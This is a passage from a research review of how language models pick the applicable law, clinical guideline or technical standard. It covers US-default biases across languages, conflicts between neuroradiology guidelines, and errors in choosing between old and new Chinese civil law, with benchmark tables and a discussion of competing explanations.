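Some of the traps ask which Saudi article contains a right that the GDPR has but the Saudi law does not. These are the rights to move personal data to another service (GDPR Article 20), to object to its use (Article 21), and to be protected from automated decisions (Article 22). Alrajeh found no GDPR article numbers in 15 answers to these questions, so the models did not always cite the most familiar number. When they invented a citation, they used some other Saudi article.

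Naming the Saudi law was enough to stop the models from using the GDPR's numbers. This is good evidence against a crude version of the frequency explanation, in which the best-known law on a subject overrides whatever law the question is about. It is weaker evidence against a milder effect, because a model that used the GDPR's number 18% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never doing so in 15 answers.

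The questions also made the choice of law easy, because they named the Saudi law and the instructions confined the models to it. A user in Riyadh is more likely to describe a problem and ask what the rules are. A model might then answer with the GDPR, but the experiment did not test this.

### Deadlines that are in the regulations

The Saudi law leaves operational deadlines, such as the 72 hours an organisation has to report a data breach, to its implementing regulations. No article of the law sets these deadlines, but when asked which article does, the models named one in 6 of 9 answers. This 67% fabrication rate was the highest in the study, but with only nine answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 88%.

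In these cases the regulations govern the deadline, but the models cited the statute, which is probably better known. The GDPR may also have played a part, because it sets a 72-hour deadline in Article 33 of its main text. A model that had learned this arrangement might place the Saudi deadline in an article of the statute too, even though it did not copy the GDPR's article number.

The wording of the questions is a simpler explanation, because asking which article of the law sets a deadline implies that one of them does. When a question paired an article with the wrong subject, Alrajeh's models accepted the false pairing 19% of the time. Asking only where the deadline comes from, without mentioning the law or its articles, would show how many of the errors the wording caused.

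### Questions that name no country

Alrajeh's questions always named the law, and the language of the question hardly mattered. Language matters much more when the question doesn't say where the user is. The model then relies on a *jurisdictional default*, the country or region whose law it assumes when the question names none.

For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". They removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies, and prepared each prompt in English and Chinese. They gave the prompts to four models from American developers and three from Chinese ones under three conditions: no instructions, instructions to be helpful and concise, and instructions to give only the single best answer. A bilingual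 annotator recorded which country's system each of the 2,520 answers described, and a second annotator agreed on 83% of a sample of 150.

The table combines the results for all seven models.

| Instructions | English prompt: US system | English prompt: several countries or none | Chinese prompt: China's system | Chinese prompt: several countries or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 72% | 51% | 48% |
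| Be helpful | 25% | 73% | 45% | 53% |
| Give one answer | 74.5% | 9% | 53.3% | 43% |

All seven models described the US system more often in English and China's more often in Chinese, under all three sets of instructions. The developer's home country does not explain this. When told to give one answer to an English prompt, the Chinese developers' models described the US system 81% of the time, compared with 70% for the American developers' models.

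Telling the models to give one answer tripled the share of English answers that were about the United States. Without that instruction, the models usually compared several countries or stayed general, so their American default often did not show. The instruction made little difference in Chinese, where about half the answers described China's system even without it.

These figures aren't error rates, because nobody asked the questions from a real place and so there was no right country to choose. Wang and Suresh recorded which legal system each answer described, but did not check whether it cited authorities accurately. The harm they have in mind occurs when the user lives outside the country whose law the answer describes. They mention a report that Canadian accountants were correcting AI tax advice that had applied American rules to Canadian taxpayers.

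### Familiarity or a sensible guess

The frequency explanation attributes these defaults to how often words occur together within one language. English text about income tax mentions the US Internal Revenue Service more often than its counterparts in Ireland or New Zealand. A model that has learned these associations will give American terms a higher probability when asked about income tax in English. Chinese text about income tax presumably mentions mainland institutions most. Wang and Suresh suggest this mechanism and that later training may have strengthened it, since many of the people who rate models' answers work from an American point of view. They tested neither idea and did not count how often such terms occur in any training text.

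The rival explanation is that language is reasonable evidence of where someone lives. Most people who read and write Chinese live in mainland China. The Chinese prompts also used simplified characters, which are standard on the mainland but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. One prompt included the term for administrative reconsideration, a procedure under mainland law. A well-informed person who had to infer the country from these prompts would also choose China.

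English is weaker evidence because people use it in so many countries, but the United States may still be the best single guess. Suppose 45% of the people who ask about unemployment insurance in English live there, and no other country accounts for more than 15%. A model that has to give one answer should then describe the US system every time. Wang and Suresh ran the models with very little randomness, so each model nearly always gave the answer to which it assigned the highest probability. The 74.5% figure therefore doesn't mean that the models assigned a 74.5% probability to the user being American, or that they overestimated the number of American users.

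The models' caution also partly fits the idea of a sensible guess. With no instructions, 72% of the English answers avoided settling on one country, compared with 48% of the Chinese ones, as expected if English is weaker evidence of location. But when the models had to give one answer, only 9% of the English answers stayed general, compared with 43% of the Chinese ones. The sensible-guess explanation does not predict this reversal.

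Both explanations can be true, because a country with many speakers of a language also produces much of the text in it. To separate them, researchers would need topics or languages for which speakers and text are not concentrated in the same countries, for example where a country has many English-speaking users but little is written in English about its law.

Even a sensible guess about the user's country may be too uncertain to act on. Under Demir's illustrative penalty for wrong citations, a model should cite a law only if it is about 91% sure that the law applies, and few English questions could make it that sure of the user's country. Whichever explanation is correct, Wang and Suresh seem right to recommend asking where the user is or stating at the start which country the answer covers.

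### American answers in other languages

Questions in languages other than English are a better test of the American default, because someone who asks in Indonesian about the legal drinking age is probably not asking about the United States.

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, translated 44 such questions into 12 languages. Among other things, the questions ask for the emergency phone number, the retirement age and the length of parental leave. The researchers collected the correct answers for 49 combinations of language and country, which makes 2,156 questions with answers, and tested 32 models. They measured the American default as

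B = P(observed US answer) − P(expected US answer)

The measure takes how often a model's response includes the US answer and subtracts how often that answer is right in the countries where people speak the language. The subtraction allows for coincidences. Indonesia's drinking age, for example, is 21, the same as in the United States, so a model that answers 21 in Indonesian may simply be correct.

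Across the 11 languages other than English, the models gave the US answer 50% of the time, compared with the 26% expected from chance overlap. B therefore averaged 0.24, ranging from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. Inferring location from language doesn't easily explain this, because the languages suggested somewhere other than the United States.

Most of these responses did not replace the local answer, however. In 17.5% of all responses, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one without being asked, as when it answered a Korean question about the international dialling code with the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. In another 8.7%, it gave an answer that is right in the United States and in some, but not all, of the countries that share the language. For Spanish speakers, for example, 911 is the right emergency number in Mexico but not in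 Spain. The American answer replaced the local one in 6.5% of responses, as when one model, asked in French when the constitution was signed, gave the date of the US Constitution.

The low score for the category labelled law does not show that legal questions are safe from the American default. B was only 0.052 there, the lowest of the five categories, but the category has just three questions, on jaywalking fines, paid holiday and pepper spray, and the US answer was right by coincidence 54% of the time. Mor-Lan and colleagues put other legal questions, on the drinking age, parental leave and turning right on a red light, in a category on the state and country, where B was 0.304, the highest of the five.

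Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared pretrained models with versions of the same models that had been further trained to follow instructions. The further training raised the American default in every family of models. Both versions were pretrained on the same text, so the frequency of American law in that text can't be the whole cause. The further-trained versions tended to list more answers to each question, and the more answers a model added, the more its American default rose (correlation 0.95). The further training seems to have taught the models to offer alternatives, which are usually American, and the frequency of American law in the pretraining text could still explain why.

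Among countries that share a language, models favoured the more populous ones. The logarithm of population accounted for about 41% of the variation, so a country with ten times as many speakers scored only modestly higher. In French, for instance, France appeared too often, and Haiti, Mali and Congo too seldom. This result also fits both explanations, since a bigger country has more users and usually more text. Some of the 32 models, such as OLMo, have public training data, so researchers could count how often each country is mentioned and test whether those counts predict the defaults better than population does.

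In a final test, the questions stated the country, for example "Locale: Mexico", so each had one right answer. Among models that got more than 70% of these questions right, the more accurate ones tended to give the American answer in a larger share of their errors (correlation 0.64). This suggests that ignorance is not the only cause of the errors, because better knowledge should make errors rarer without raising the share that are American. The more accurate models did not necessarily give American answers more often, since they made fewer errors in total.

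### Real questions from users

*WildSEEK* contains 3,077 English questions that people had asked chatbots, mostly about money, health, safety and personal values. Only 247 are about law. The researchers collected answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and had another model judge them by the benchmark's criterion on unexplained American defaults.

Without web search, 9.13% of the answers failed, compared with 13.13% with search. The failure rate rose from about 10% to 21% for Claude and from 3–5% to 8–10% for GPT-5.4, but fell from about 14% to 9% for Gemini. The researchers tested only whether search reduced failures, and found a significant reduction only for Gemini. They did not test whether the increases could be due to chance. If the increases are real, one likely reason is that American pages are prominent in search results, and a model can pick up an American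 default from them even if it has none of its own.

These rates are far below the 74.5% that Wang and Suresh found, but the two measures differ too much to compare directly. Many of the real questions have the same answer everywhere, and nobody had told the models to give a single answer.

The measure is also imprecise. When two of the researchers marked a sample by hand, their agreement on this criterion was low. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.28 before they discussed their differences and 0.40 afterwards. Some of the penalised answers may also have suited the person who asked. One question asked whether government agencies hire appraisal trainees, and the answer listed American agencies and the US government's jobs website. The question names no country, but an American may well have written it.

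### Clinical guidelines

Medicine is better for testing which guideline a model chooses, because professional bodies in different countries publish conflicting guidelines for the same patient. After a suspected stroke, for example, American practice is to start with a CT scan to rule out bleeding quickly, while French practice favours an early MRI.

For *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (2026), Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues wrote 30 cases in which an American guideline on brain and spine imaging conflicts with one from France, Britain, Canada or a European body. They first gave each case to three models from spring 2025 without naming a guideline or country. OpenAI's o3, France's Mistral Large and China's DeepSeek R1 each followed the American guideline in 27 of the 30 cases. When they translated the cases into French, the models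 still followed the American guideline in 24 to 26.

Language thus made much less difference here than it did for Wang and Suresh's legal prompts. A French doctor who asked in French would usually have got American advice. No answer in this part of the experiment was strictly wrong, though, because the cases did not include the patient's location. Each case also compared the American guideline with only one other. Where most other countries agree with the American guideline, a model that followed the majority view would appear to favour the United States.

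In the second part, the researchers told the models which guideline to use, so every question had a right answer. They repeated the test with web search, and again with the full guideline attached. The table gives the share of cases in which each model followed the assigned guideline.

| What the model received | Origin of guideline | o3 | Mistral Large | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the guideline | US | 77% | 80% | 87% |
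| Name of the guideline | Other | 37% | 30% | 30% |
| Name and web search | US | 90% | 83% | 80% |
| Name and web search | Other | 80% | 63% | 50% |
| Name and full text | US | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| Name and full text | Other | 90% | 80% | 87% |

When given only a guideline's name, the models followed American guidelines more than twice as often as the others. The results with the full text suggest that much of the problem was a lack of knowledge rather than a stubborn preference for the more familiar authority, because the models mostly stopped favoring American practice after reading a French guideline. They may have known the French guideline's name but not its recommendations, and given the most common practice instead. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers used the companies' programming interfaces for the first test and their public websites for the tests with search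 and attachments.

Bazerbachi and colleagues say unbalanced training data is "almost certainly" the main cause. They point to the dominance of English in medical publishing and to a study of 77 lung cancer guidelines, in which American research made up 30.6% of the citations and no other country's research reached 15%. This evidence shows how prominent English-language and American research is, but the researchers had no access to the models' training text. Three models from three continents did behave alike, which supports a shared cause, and much of their training text is probably the same.

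*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, with 731 patient cases about differences between the American and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors. The researchers used a model to find the differences and write the cases, each with separate marking criteria for the two editions. Web search improved the adherence of Google's Gemini models to the international guidance by 4.2 percentage points, but the models did much better when given the guideline itself.

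In the neuroradiology study, too, the guideline's text helped more than search did, which again suggests that missing knowledge was much of the problem. The international edition draws on American guidelines as well as British, European and other ones, so the two editions are less distinct than their labels suggest.

Both studies grade what a model recommends, and a model can recommend the right scan without naming a guideline. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) comes closer to testing citation, because it measures whether models detect clinical guidelines as well as whether they follow them. Its guidelines come from bodies in China, Japan, Australia, Britain and Canada, among others. Comparing detection rates across these bodies would show whether models recognise guidelines from the better-known ones more readily.

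### Building codes and technical standards

The closest test on building codes with fixed answers covers Hong Kong. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, wrote 400 multiple-choice questions about the territory's fire safety code with the help of GPT-5, and had local architects and a fire engineer check them. They asked each question twice, once saying it was about the Hong Kong code and once without mentioning any place.

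They tested 12 models, two of them in two modes, for 14 sets of results. Leaving out Hong Kong lowered accuracy in 12 of the 14, raised it in one and made no difference in one. The average drop was about 2.5 percentage points, or 10 questions out of 400. Grok-4 fell the most, from 90% to 83.75%, and Claude Opus fell from 86% to 81.25%. Qwen Plus rose from 79.5% to 81.75%.

If a model fell back on American or British codes whenever a question named no place, it should lose accuracy on those questions, and most of the models did lose accuracy. The drop was small, but many of the questions test principles that most fire codes share, such as keeping escape routes out of rooms where people store flammable goods. A model could answer those correctly from another country's code. Qiu and colleagues did not record whether the wrong options matched foreign rules, so their results can't show what the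 models used in place of the Hong Kong code.

Writing the foreign rule into the wrong options would solve that problem. *CrossLex* (2026), a legal benchmark covering China, California and Germany, does this for contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. Some of its wrong answers state another jurisdiction's rule, others cite the wrong law, and each question has only one defensible answer. It would be evidence of a default to Californian law if a model mostly chose Californian rules when it got German questions wrong, but rarely chose German rules when it got Californian questions wrong. Researchers would still need to estimate how common each rule is in training text before attributing the default to frequency.

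There seems to be no published experiment like the one for Hong Kong, with defined right answers, on whether models cite a well-known private technical standard where another country's standard governs. There is one on standards that a newer edition has replaced. *WildSEEK*'s criterion covers American fire protection codes, but the benchmark has no answer key for which standard the user needed.

Toy safety would be a good subject for such an experiment. A matched pair could describe the same toy on sale in Ohio and in Germany. In Ohio the toy has to meet ASTM F963, which Congress made mandatory. In Germany the EU's toy safety legislation governs, and the manufacturer can use the European standard EN 71 to show compliance. A model that cited ASTM F963 for both would have failed to account for the country. One that called EN 71 compulsory would have chosen the right standard but misstated its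 legal status. Graders should score these as separate errors.

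## Choosing between the old and the new version of a law

A model can cite a law from the right country but the wrong period. Legislatures amend and replace statutes, while courts decide disputes about events from years earlier. A model may then have to choose between two laws from the same place on the same subject, where only the timing of the events determines which one applies.

### A guarantee from 2016

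Suppose a Chinese company guaranteed a loan in 2016, and the contract didn't say whether the lender had to pursue the borrower first. A court decides the dispute in 2023. China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced several older statutes, including the Security Law of 1995. The Security Law let the lender demand the money directly from the guarantor, but the Code generally requires the lender to pursue the borrower first.

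The Security Law governs because of *non-retroactivity*, the principle that the law in force when events happened determines their legal effect. Under the Chinese Supreme People's Court's rules for the Code, as summarised by Conventus Law (2021), the old law covers facts from before 2021, but the Code applies if those facts continue after it took effect. Disputes often last long enough for this to matter. Procuratorate Daily's *保证期间* (2025) describes a dispute, still going on in December 2023, over a guarantee letter from December 2015.

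As an exception, the Code can apply to earlier events where it better protects people's rights or fills a gap in the old law. For example, the Code lets nieces and nephews inherit in place of a parent who has died, which the old Succession Law did not. The court's rules extend this to people who died before 2021 without any other heir, unless someone has already dealt with the estate. A model therefore can't always find the governing law by checking whether the events happened before the Code took effect.

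### Old-law and new-law cases

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* introduces TALD-Bench (short for "temporal applicable-law determination"), a test built from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024. Half of the judgments apply the Code and half apply the statutes it replaced. A model reads the facts and the plaintiff's claims and must name the provisions that apply. The researchers removed the court's reasoning from the input and used the court's citations as the answer key. Two legally trained members of the team checked about 1% of the judgments for extraction errors.

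The score for a case is

TALD score = (provisions for which the model names the right version) / (provisions that the model or the court selects)

Suppose a court applied the old Contract Law to a loan and the old Security Law to its guarantee. A model that cites the Contract Law for the loan but the new Code for the guarantee gets one of two right and scores 0.5. The score also falls if the model leaves out a provision or adds an irrelevant one, so it reflects more than the choice of version.

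To limit costs, the researchers drew 100 cases from each half, repeated this four times, and gave the same cases to all nine models. The table shows average scores in each model's main reasoning setting. The last column shows the results when the instructions included a short reminder to consider timing.

| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
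| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without the reminder, every model scored more than 0.70 when the Code governed, but none reached 0.25 when an older statute did. Claude Opus 4.6 scored second best on cases under the Code and worst on cases under older statutes, so a test that used only Code cases would have been very misleading about this model.

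The researchers also sorted the errors by type, weighting each one by the number of laws the case required, so a miss in a case that required three laws counted as a third of an error. Across the nine models, 69% to 94% of the weighted errors came from citing the Code where an older statute governed. At most 14% came from citing an older statute where the Code governed. An answer that cited both versions also counted as an error, so some of these errors may be hedges, like the American answers that models added to correct local ones in the study by Mor-Lan and colleagues.

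Newer models do better on old-law cases, but they still score lower on them than on new-law cases. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.41 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.32 on old-law cases, while both scored about 0.7 on new-law cases. Some of the improvement may come from citing old law more often in general. For example, when GPT-5.6 Luna went from no reasoning to high effort, its score rose from 0.03 to 0.33 on old-law cases but fell from 0.80 to 0.60 on new-law cases.

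### Whether the models lacked knowledge

The researchers conclude that missing knowledge is probably not the main cause of the errors. They showed the models 50 provisions and asked whether each came from the Code or from an earlier statute. The models were right 88% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also correctly answered more than 80% of 16 questions about the timing rules, such as which law governs a dispute over facts from before the Code when no exception applies.

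However, choosing between two options is easier than recalling an answer. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave models the name of a Chinese statute and a date, and asked which version was in force. The best result was about 61%. Many errors concerned only the label that identifies the version, which GPT-5.4 often left out. Models did much better when they only had to judge whether a given version was in force on a given date, and several got more than 90% right with reasoning switched on. These results weaken the claim that models know the versions of Chinese statutes well. They matter less for TALD-Bench, because the Contract Law and the Civil Code have different names and a model can cite either without a version label.

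More reasoning did not reliably improve scores on old-law cases. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.02 without reasoning to 0.24 at high effort, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 0.01 and 0.03 at every level. Qwen3-30B scored 0.29 in its ordinary version and 0.02 in its reasoning version. The 0.29 was the highest of the nine models' old-law scores in any setting without a reminder, although Qwen3-30B is much smaller than most of the others and does worse than many of them on general reasoning tests.

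### A reminder about timing

The short reminder was to pay attention to when events happened, when laws take effect, and retroactivity. Although it didn't explain how to choose between old and new law, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from about 0.14 to as much as 0.50, depending on the reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose only to between 0.10 and 0.13. A longer hint explaining non-retroactivity and its exceptions raised it to about 0.16 at the model's highest setting.

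The researchers take this as evidence that models have abilities they do not use by default. That is plausible, because the short reminder contains no law that a model could copy into its answer. But the researchers tried the hints only on old-law cases. A model that became more likely to cite old law regardless of the facts would also have improved, and mentioning retroactivity could easily have that effect. In the Bayesian formula above, a hint could increase the weight on the facts (β) or shift the starting odds towards old law. Giving the same reminder with new-law cases would help to distinguish these explanations. If scores on those cases held steady, the model would be making better use of the dates.

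The researchers also looked for signs that the hints made models reconsider. They ran four open models on their own machines and measured the entropy of the models' next-token predictions:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. H is zero when the model is certain of the next token, and about 0.69 when it splits its probability evenly between two tokens. The researchers averaged H over the points in a model's written reasoning that name a law or discuss its effect over time. Both hints raised the average score and entropy in all four models. With the longer hint, Qwen3-30B's score rose from 0.02 to 0.45 and its entropy from 0.32 to 0.46.

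This fits the idea that models normally settle on the Code too quickly and that a hint makes them less certain. But entropy can't show whether a model compared two statutes, since uncertainty about wording also raises it. The hints may also have changed what the models wrote about, so the averages may come from different kinds of sentences. Higher entropy doesn't always come with a better score either. Qwen3-235B's entropy was slightly higher with the long hint than with the short one, but its score was 0.52 with both.

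These scores also depend on how researchers run a model. With the short reminder, Qwen3-235B scored 0.52 on the researchers' own machines but 0.33 through a hosted service, even though the instructions and settings were the same.

### Is this an effect of frequency?

People had been writing about the repealed statutes for decades when the Code took effect in 2021. The Succession Law dates from 1985 and the Contract Law from 1999. If the old statutes are more common in training text and models cite the most common law, their errors should favour old law, but they favoured new law. However, the researchers did not count how often either appears in training text. The Code drew wide attention, and people publish more online than they did in the 1990s, so it may now be more common than any statute it replaced.

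Two papers differ on whether training text favors old or current law. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026), a study of French tax law, says that training text over-represents current law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) raises the possibility that in India, the volume of older court decisions overwhelms recent changes to statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act. Both could be right about their own countries, but only counts of training text could confirm it.

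Models do not seem to know the newest law best. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to recite provisions of Chinese law as they stood in a given year. Accuracy was highest for versions from 2021 and 2022. Fan and colleagues attribute this peak to the models' training cutoffs, although several of the models came out in 2025. The older models that Dahl and colleagues tested also recalled the newest cases poorly. So a general tendency to remember the latest law best can't explain a preference for the Code.

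A second possibility is that models favor new law because it may be the right answer to most current questions. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite law that has since changed. But among Supreme Court decisions from the 2020s, more than 80% match the current text. If Chinese disputes are similar, a model that assumes current law will usually be right about recent ones. TALD-Bench overstates how often that assumption would fail in everyday use, because half of its cases fall under old law.

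Even so, a sensible base rate doesn't justify most of these errors. Clear dates should outweigh it, just as naming the Department of Veterans Affairs settles which appeal deadline applies. A model that cites the new law despite clear dates gives those dates too little weight or starts with odds that favour new law far too strongly. The base rate is a better justification when the dates are unclear or one of the exceptions might apply.

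A third possibility is that models have learned a general preference for current law. Most users want up-to-date answers, and later training may reward models for giving them. Legal benchmarks would not discourage this preference, because Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 of them from 19 jurisdictions and found that none grades a model on which version of the law it used.

Some evidence supports a learned preference. The ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B presumably share most of their pretraining text, but their old-law scores were 0.29 and 0.02, so the frequency of each law in that text can't be the whole explanation. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) also describes an experiment in which Fang and colleagues added invented publication dates to passages. Models ranked the passages with later dates higher, and frequency can't explain that result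 because the content of the passages stayed the same. However, ranking search results is a different task from deciding which law governs.

### Mistakes in the other direction

Prior and colleagues also tested German statutes with 312 questions, checking whether models applied a new version too early or an old version too late. In one question, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver on 3 March 2017, although a judge is available. The order was unlawful because the traffic-offence exception to the rule requiring a judge's order came into force only that August. A model that applies today's text would call it lawful.

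In closed-book answers to 113 such questions, each about a single old provision, models got full marks for the version 12% to 35% of the time. On 115 questions about amendments made after their training ended, they did so 5% to 14% of the time. The models don't always favour new law. In the second group they often confidently applied the old rule, since they couldn't cite amendments they had never seen.

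Prior and colleagues describe their evidence that models have a built-in preference for newer law as mixed. They split the questions about old law at October 2014 and found that models did significantly better on questions about the later period only when they used web search. This is a weak test of the preference because it shows whether older periods are harder, but not whether a model that got a question wrong had used the current version of the law.

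*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines 31 kinds of change to a statute, such as widening its scope or removing a condition. The study tested five systems that predict court outcomes, comparing their predictions before and after each change. The systems did well when the change should have made no difference, but poorly when it should have changed the outcome. A system that ignored the statute would show the same pattern. The systems also did better when a change was explicit than when the wording only implied it, which suggests that they may rely on keywords.

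These systems often failed to adapt to a new rule, while the models in TALD-Bench often used a new rule where it did not apply. In both cases, the answers seem to depend too little on the facts or text that should decide them, but a preference for newer law can explain only the errors in TALD-Bench.

### How to separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results in the three experiments below. In the second, the researchers would invent two versions of a statute, so that neither could be familiar from training, and give the model the full text of both.

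| Experiment | If models follow frequency | If models follow a base rate | If models prefer current law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use laws whose old version is far more common in training text | They favour the old version | They favour whichever version usually governs | They favour the new version |
| Use two invented versions and state the decisive date clearly | They favour neither | They favour neither | They favour the version labelled newer |
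| Tell the model that half of the cases fall under old law | Little changes | They make fewer errors on old-law cases | Little changes |

The first experiment needs a model whose training text is public, so that researchers can count mentions of each version. The second should pair each version's text with both date labels, in case one version is easier to apply. A model could also combine these tendencies. For instance, it might learn in later training that current law is usually right, then apply that lesson even when the dates are clear.

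### Finding the law by date

If models mostly lack the old text, giving it to them should help. Cymbler and colleagues asked 11 models 209 questions about figures in French tax law on a stated date. The standard rate of corporate tax, for example, was 33⅓% in 2018 and is 25% now. The models answered 2.7% of the questions correctly when the software supplied only the current text, and 98.3% when it searched for the version in force on the date in the question.

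The first figure is low largely by design, because almost every question the researchers kept has an answer that no longer appears in the current text. They also dropped any question that a model had answered from memory in earlier trials, so the closed-book score of 3.0% does not fairly measure what models know. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that models can use an old version when they are given it.

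The Thai benchmark measures how much models' scores fall when they are given the wrong version of a law. In one case from 2014, a woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the woman's social security. The law at the time did not include siblings, but a 2015 amendment added them. A model that read the old text rejected the claim, as the court had, and the same model accepted it after reading the current text. Across 13 models, scores fell by an average of 0.25 points out of 10 when the models read the current text of an amended section. They fell by 0.45 points where the rule itself had changed and did not fall where only the wording had.

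Fan and colleagues built LegalSearch-R1, a search agent that looks up Chinese law by date. It has 7 billion parameters and can search the web and a collection of 16 major statutes in all their historical versions. Each article is labeled with the dates it was in force. The software extracts a date from the agent's query and ranks only the versions in force on that date. The researchers trained the agent by rewarding correct answers, and it learned to include dates in its searches. It made 502 dated queries on the main test tasks, compared with 97 to 227 for other search agents.

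LegalSearch-R1 scored 96.7 out of 100 for reciting provisions as of a given year, while the best model without the statute collection scored 63.3. This task tests finding the right text, which the collection makes much easier. On the other six main tasks, LegalSearch-R1 averaged 49.1, about the same as the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2, which averaged 48.4. In an example about an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, the agent retrieved the old Inheritance Law, under which a recorded will could not override a notarised one. The comparison systems applied the Code and reached the opposite answer.

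A date filter works only if it uses the right date. The Thai benchmark uses the date of the court's decision. For the 2016 guarantee, that would be 2023, and the filter would return the Civil Code. A filter set to 2016 would return the Security Law, which governs the guarantee. Checking whether a newer law has replaced the Security Law would not help, because the Security Law still governs this guarantee even though the Code has replaced it. The date of the events is not always enough either. If a niece claims the estate of an aunt who died in 2019 with no other heir, a filter set to 2019 would leave out the provision of the Code that lets the niece inherit.

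## Whether models respond to the facts or recognise the case

In TALD-Bench, models often cited the Civil Code when the dates in the case meant that an older statute applied. In other experiments, models did change their answers when a legally important detail changed, and they could still identify a court's holding after researchers disguised the case. They did much worse when none of the available answers was right.

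### Changing one detail

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had GPT-4o decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, repeating an earlier experiment on 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetically the case portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Sympathy had slightly influenced the human judges, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* In this single simulated case, GPT-4o's decisions were affected by a legally relevant detail but not by an irrelevant one.

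A larger test gave less encouraging results. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) edited the facts of short Chinese criminal cases. Some edits changed which statutes apply, such as making an intentional act negligent. Others left the applicable statutes the same, such as adding a reference to a similar statute that does not cover the facts. When the applicable statutes changed, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing the statutes it cited and 0.69 for whether those statutes were correct. But when an edit added misleading material that should have made no difference, it kept the same statutes in only about 6% of cases.

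The 0.74 figure counts any change as a success, so a model that changed its statutes after every edit would get a perfect score. The 0.69 figure is better evidence that GPT-5.2 responded to the facts. The misleading additions were designed to be hard to ignore, and included invented authorities and instructions to reach a particular verdict. Some of the changes may be random, because a model can list different statutes when asked the same question twice.

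Chen and colleagues also looked at groups of statutes that are easy to confuse, such as those on theft and fraud. When a case called for a statute from one of these groups, GPT-5.2 left it out 39% of the time but cited a similar but incorrect one only 6% of the time. The study did not measure how common the statutes are.

### The CaseHOLD questions

Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) introduced CaseHOLD, a set of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, in *When Does Pretraining Help?* They took passages from American opinions in which the judge cites a case and summarises its holding in parentheses, then removed the summary and made it one of five options. The four wrong options are real holdings from other citations, which software picked because their wording resembles that of the right one.

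In one question, a judge discusses whether restaurants confused consumers by using the Delmonico's name without permission, then cites *CommScope v. CommScope*. The correct option is that the plaintiff had a claim because the defendant deliberately registered a company name confusingly similar to the plaintiff's trademark. Two of the wrong options concern a broken promise to buy insurance and interference with someone's business or contracts. A law student got 94% right on a pilot version of the test.

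CaseHOLD tests whether a model can work out what a case supports in a given passage. The judge has already chosen the case, so the questions don't test whether the model would cite an authority that applies or governs.

### Removing names and citations

The opinions behind CaseHOLD are public, and models have probably seen many of them in training, so a model could answer by remembering the case instead of reading the passage. Arvin (2025) tested this in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* by having GPT-4o-mini replace every case name and citation with an invented one. For example, *In re Allstate* became *In re Nationwide*. GPT-4o's macro F1, which averages F1 over the five answer letters, fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same.

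Demir repeated this test on ten models, nine of them newer than Arvin's, and added two more versions of each question. One removes only the citation of the case whose holding the model has to find. The other removes the passage and keeps only that citation and the five options. After discarding faulty rewrites, Demir had 406 questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. Guessing would score 20%.

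| Model | Original passage | Invented names and citations | Citation removed | Citation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider | 90.1% | 89.4% | 87.7% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.6% | 76.6% | 77.6% | 53.0% |
| Mistral Small | 73.4% | 67.7% | 71.9% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 34.7% |

The strongest models picked the right holding about three times in four from the citation alone, so they seem to know many of the cases. But replacing the names and citations with invented ones lowered the ten models' accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points, so they could usually get the answer from the passage without recognising the case.

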